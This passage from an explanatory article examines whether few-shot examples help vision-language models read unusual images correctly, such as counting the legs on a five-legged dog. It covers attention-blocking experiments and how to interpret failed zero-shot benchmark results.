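| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% | 30.3 | 19.6 |

The two columns agree for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 but not for the other three. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 hardly improved on the task scores, so the evidence that the effect holds across model families comes mainly from three of the five. All five families are open models, and the researchers ran the main tests with reasoning modes off. Turning reasoning on brought no consistent improvement.

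### Whether the odd examples act as a warning

About half of the examples are odd, such as a five-legged dog and a one-legged swan. A model that sees them might infer that the pictures in this prompt are unusual and that it should not rely on its usual answers. The examples would then work as a warning, and a one-sentence warning might work as well.

Written warnings have had small effects in other studies. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what they saw, which raised average accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues told models not to assume anything from prior knowledge, which raised accuracy by 1.9 points. These studies used other pictures and mostly other models, so their gains are only roughly comparable with gains of 15 or 27 points.

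The Princeton researchers didn't test a written warning, but several of their controls bear on the question. They ran the leg-counting task on Qwen3-VL 32B with 16 examples of different kinds:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on leg counting |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals, with leg counts | 54.4% |
| Drawn shapes, with counts | 43.5% |
| Animals, with colours | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs, with shapes | 25.2% |
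| Leg-count questions and answers with blank images | 28.4% |

The drawn shapes contain no odd animals, yet they produced about half of the full gain, so a warning that the animals are unusual can't be the whole explanation. The colour examples test that explanation more directly because they include animals in impossible colours, but they raised accuracy by only 2.5 points. With blank images, the leg counts remained in the text, including counts no healthy animal has, but accuracy fell below the zero-shot level. The pictures in the examples therefore mattered on this task, unlike on the photograph questions, where models ignored the demonstration images.

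These controls make it unlikely that the examples act as a general warning, but they may still act as a narrower warning about leg counts. A model that had learned to distrust the usual number of legs should make more mistakes on ordinary animals. The paper's table of gains by task shows such a drop, of 7.0 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, but its other figures imply a rise of about 7 points. They show this model's accuracy rising from 4.2% to 35.8% on the prior-conflicting animals and from 33.0% to 53.7% on all 200 animals, 90 of which are ordinary.

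The researchers didn't try a further control, using only ordinary animals as examples. A negative result would be hard to interpret, though, because "How many legs does this animal have?" can be a question about the species or about the picture, and an ordinary dog with the answer "4" fits both. Only an odd example shows which one the tester means, so the warning it gives is, in that sense, part of the task description. Comparing the examples with a written warning on the same images would show how much the examples add beyond the warning.

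Whether the examples warn the model or teach it the task, it still has to read the picture correctly to score well. This is clearest for colour, where the 32-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% on animals with unexpected colours. Avoiding the usual colour and guessing among the other five would give only 20%. The paper reports a gain of 26.7 points from a starting score of 70.0%, but its breakdown by task gives a gain of 15.3. Gemma-4's 70.1% on odd leg counts, up from 21.3%, is also far above chance. Qwen3-VL's 35.8% is much less convincing, because avoiding the usual number and guessing among the other four would give 25%.

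A model can stop giving an animal's usual number of legs and still miscount, as a test by Vo and colleagues shows. They gave two OpenAI models one normal and one five-legged example, then added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. Together, the examples and hint cut the share of o4-mini's responses that gave the usual number from 97.3% to 13.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3% because it mostly gave other wrong numbers. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but every mammal in the test had five legs, so a model that used the hint could have answered "5" without counting.

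Without the hint, the two examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 25.3% and o4-mini's to 1.8%. Vo and colleagues conclude that examples don't help, which fits o4-mini better than GPT-4.1. Some of o4-mini's replies included doubts about whether the examples were labeled correctly. The Princeton researchers attribute the weak result to too few examples and too little variety in the examples' answers.

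### What the model looks at

The Princeton researchers also studied how the examples change a model's behaviour. They used probes that match each image token to words, and sorted the tokens into two groups. In the peacock picture, tokens that match "peacock" support the habitual answer, and tokens that match "leg" support the correct one. The researchers then measured how much attention the model gave each group as it answered.

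With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B's average share of attention per token fell by 0.0029 for the "peacock" kind of token and rose by 0.0012 for the "leg" kind. If attention were spread evenly over the picture, each token would get about 0.0039. Gemma-4 31B shifted in the same direction.

To test whether the "peacock" tokens cause the errors, the researchers blocked the model from attending to them while it answered, with no examples in the prompt. As a control, they blocked the same number of other tokens at random. The table shows accuracy on leg counting:

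| Model | No change | Random tokens blocked | Habit-related tokens blocked | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |

Blocking attention to the parts of the picture that identify the animal may give the best evidence that the ability was already there. The intervention adds no information or warning, yet both models counted legs considerably better with it. Blocking habit-related tokens also worked better than blocking random ones on the other four tasks in both models, though some of these gains were small. With 16 examples, blocking the "leg" tokens in the query picture instead lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 54.4% to 24.3%.

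Alzahrani and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. Boosting attention to the parts that a model had to count raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.3 points on average, even though they picked the best of 12 settings for each model.

### When the ability is weak

Examples helped much less when the model was unreliable at the underlying skill. In pictures of animals whose leg counts conflict with the model's prior, the gains shrank as the number of legs grew, and were smallest for four and five legs. All of these pictures conflict with the prior, so the difference probably comes from the counting itself.

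To test counting when the models couldn't rely on habit, the researchers made 450 pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, 50 for each count. Examples didn't reliably improve accuracy. Their effect varied with the number of shapes, and the models did worse with examples than without them on pictures of 10 and 15 shapes.

The researchers conclude that examples can help a model select an ability it already has but can't make an unreliable ability reliable. Their evidence for the second claim comes only from counting tasks with at most 32 examples. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving at recognising eye diseases and land use when given many more examples, which is hard to explain as the model selecting an ability it already had. More examples may not teach a model to count 15 shapes, because each picture already contains everything needed for the answer.

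When examples improve a model's answer to a few-shot benchmark question that it could have answered without them, the model may have learned only which of its abilities to use.

### Reading a failed zero-shot test

A model's wrong answers are the first clue to why it failed. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, 77% of errors on altered pictures gave the usual number. Miscounting would have produced a wider spread of wrong answers, so these errors suggest that the models gave the number they had learned to expect instead of counting. The other 23% are more likely to be real failures to count.

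If adding examples corrects a model's errors, its zero-shot score understated what it can do. The model may have the ability even if the errors remain, because results can depend heavily on which examples are used. In the Princeton study, ten sets of 16 examples gave Qwen3-VL 32B an average score of 53.7% on leg counting, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. A tester who tried only one set could easily have seen a gain of 5 points or of 35.

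Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a difficulty in testing for dangerous capabilities that also applies to few-shot benchmarks. Testers can't be sure they have tried hard enough, because another technique might still raise the model's score. Failure with 16 examples is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure with none, but it isn't proof.

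A zero-shot score is still a valid measure of ordinary use when a model has a hidden ability, because someone who uploads a picture and asks a question gets the model's habitual answer, even if a better prompt would have drawn out the ability. This matters in medicine, where the unexpected finding is often the important one. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 60.8% of questions about the original medical images correctly but only 31.5% of those about edited images, and that 66.3% of its answers about the edited images followed the expected pattern.

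Zero-shot scores on ordinary pictures can overstate a model's ability. A model that recognises a dog and answers "4" when asked how many legs it has gets full credit for counting without having counted. On one test's counting questions, GPT-5 scored 93.2% on the original images and 15.1% on the edited ones. To find out whether a model can count, a tester therefore needs to use pictures that contradict its expectations and ask about them both with and without examples.
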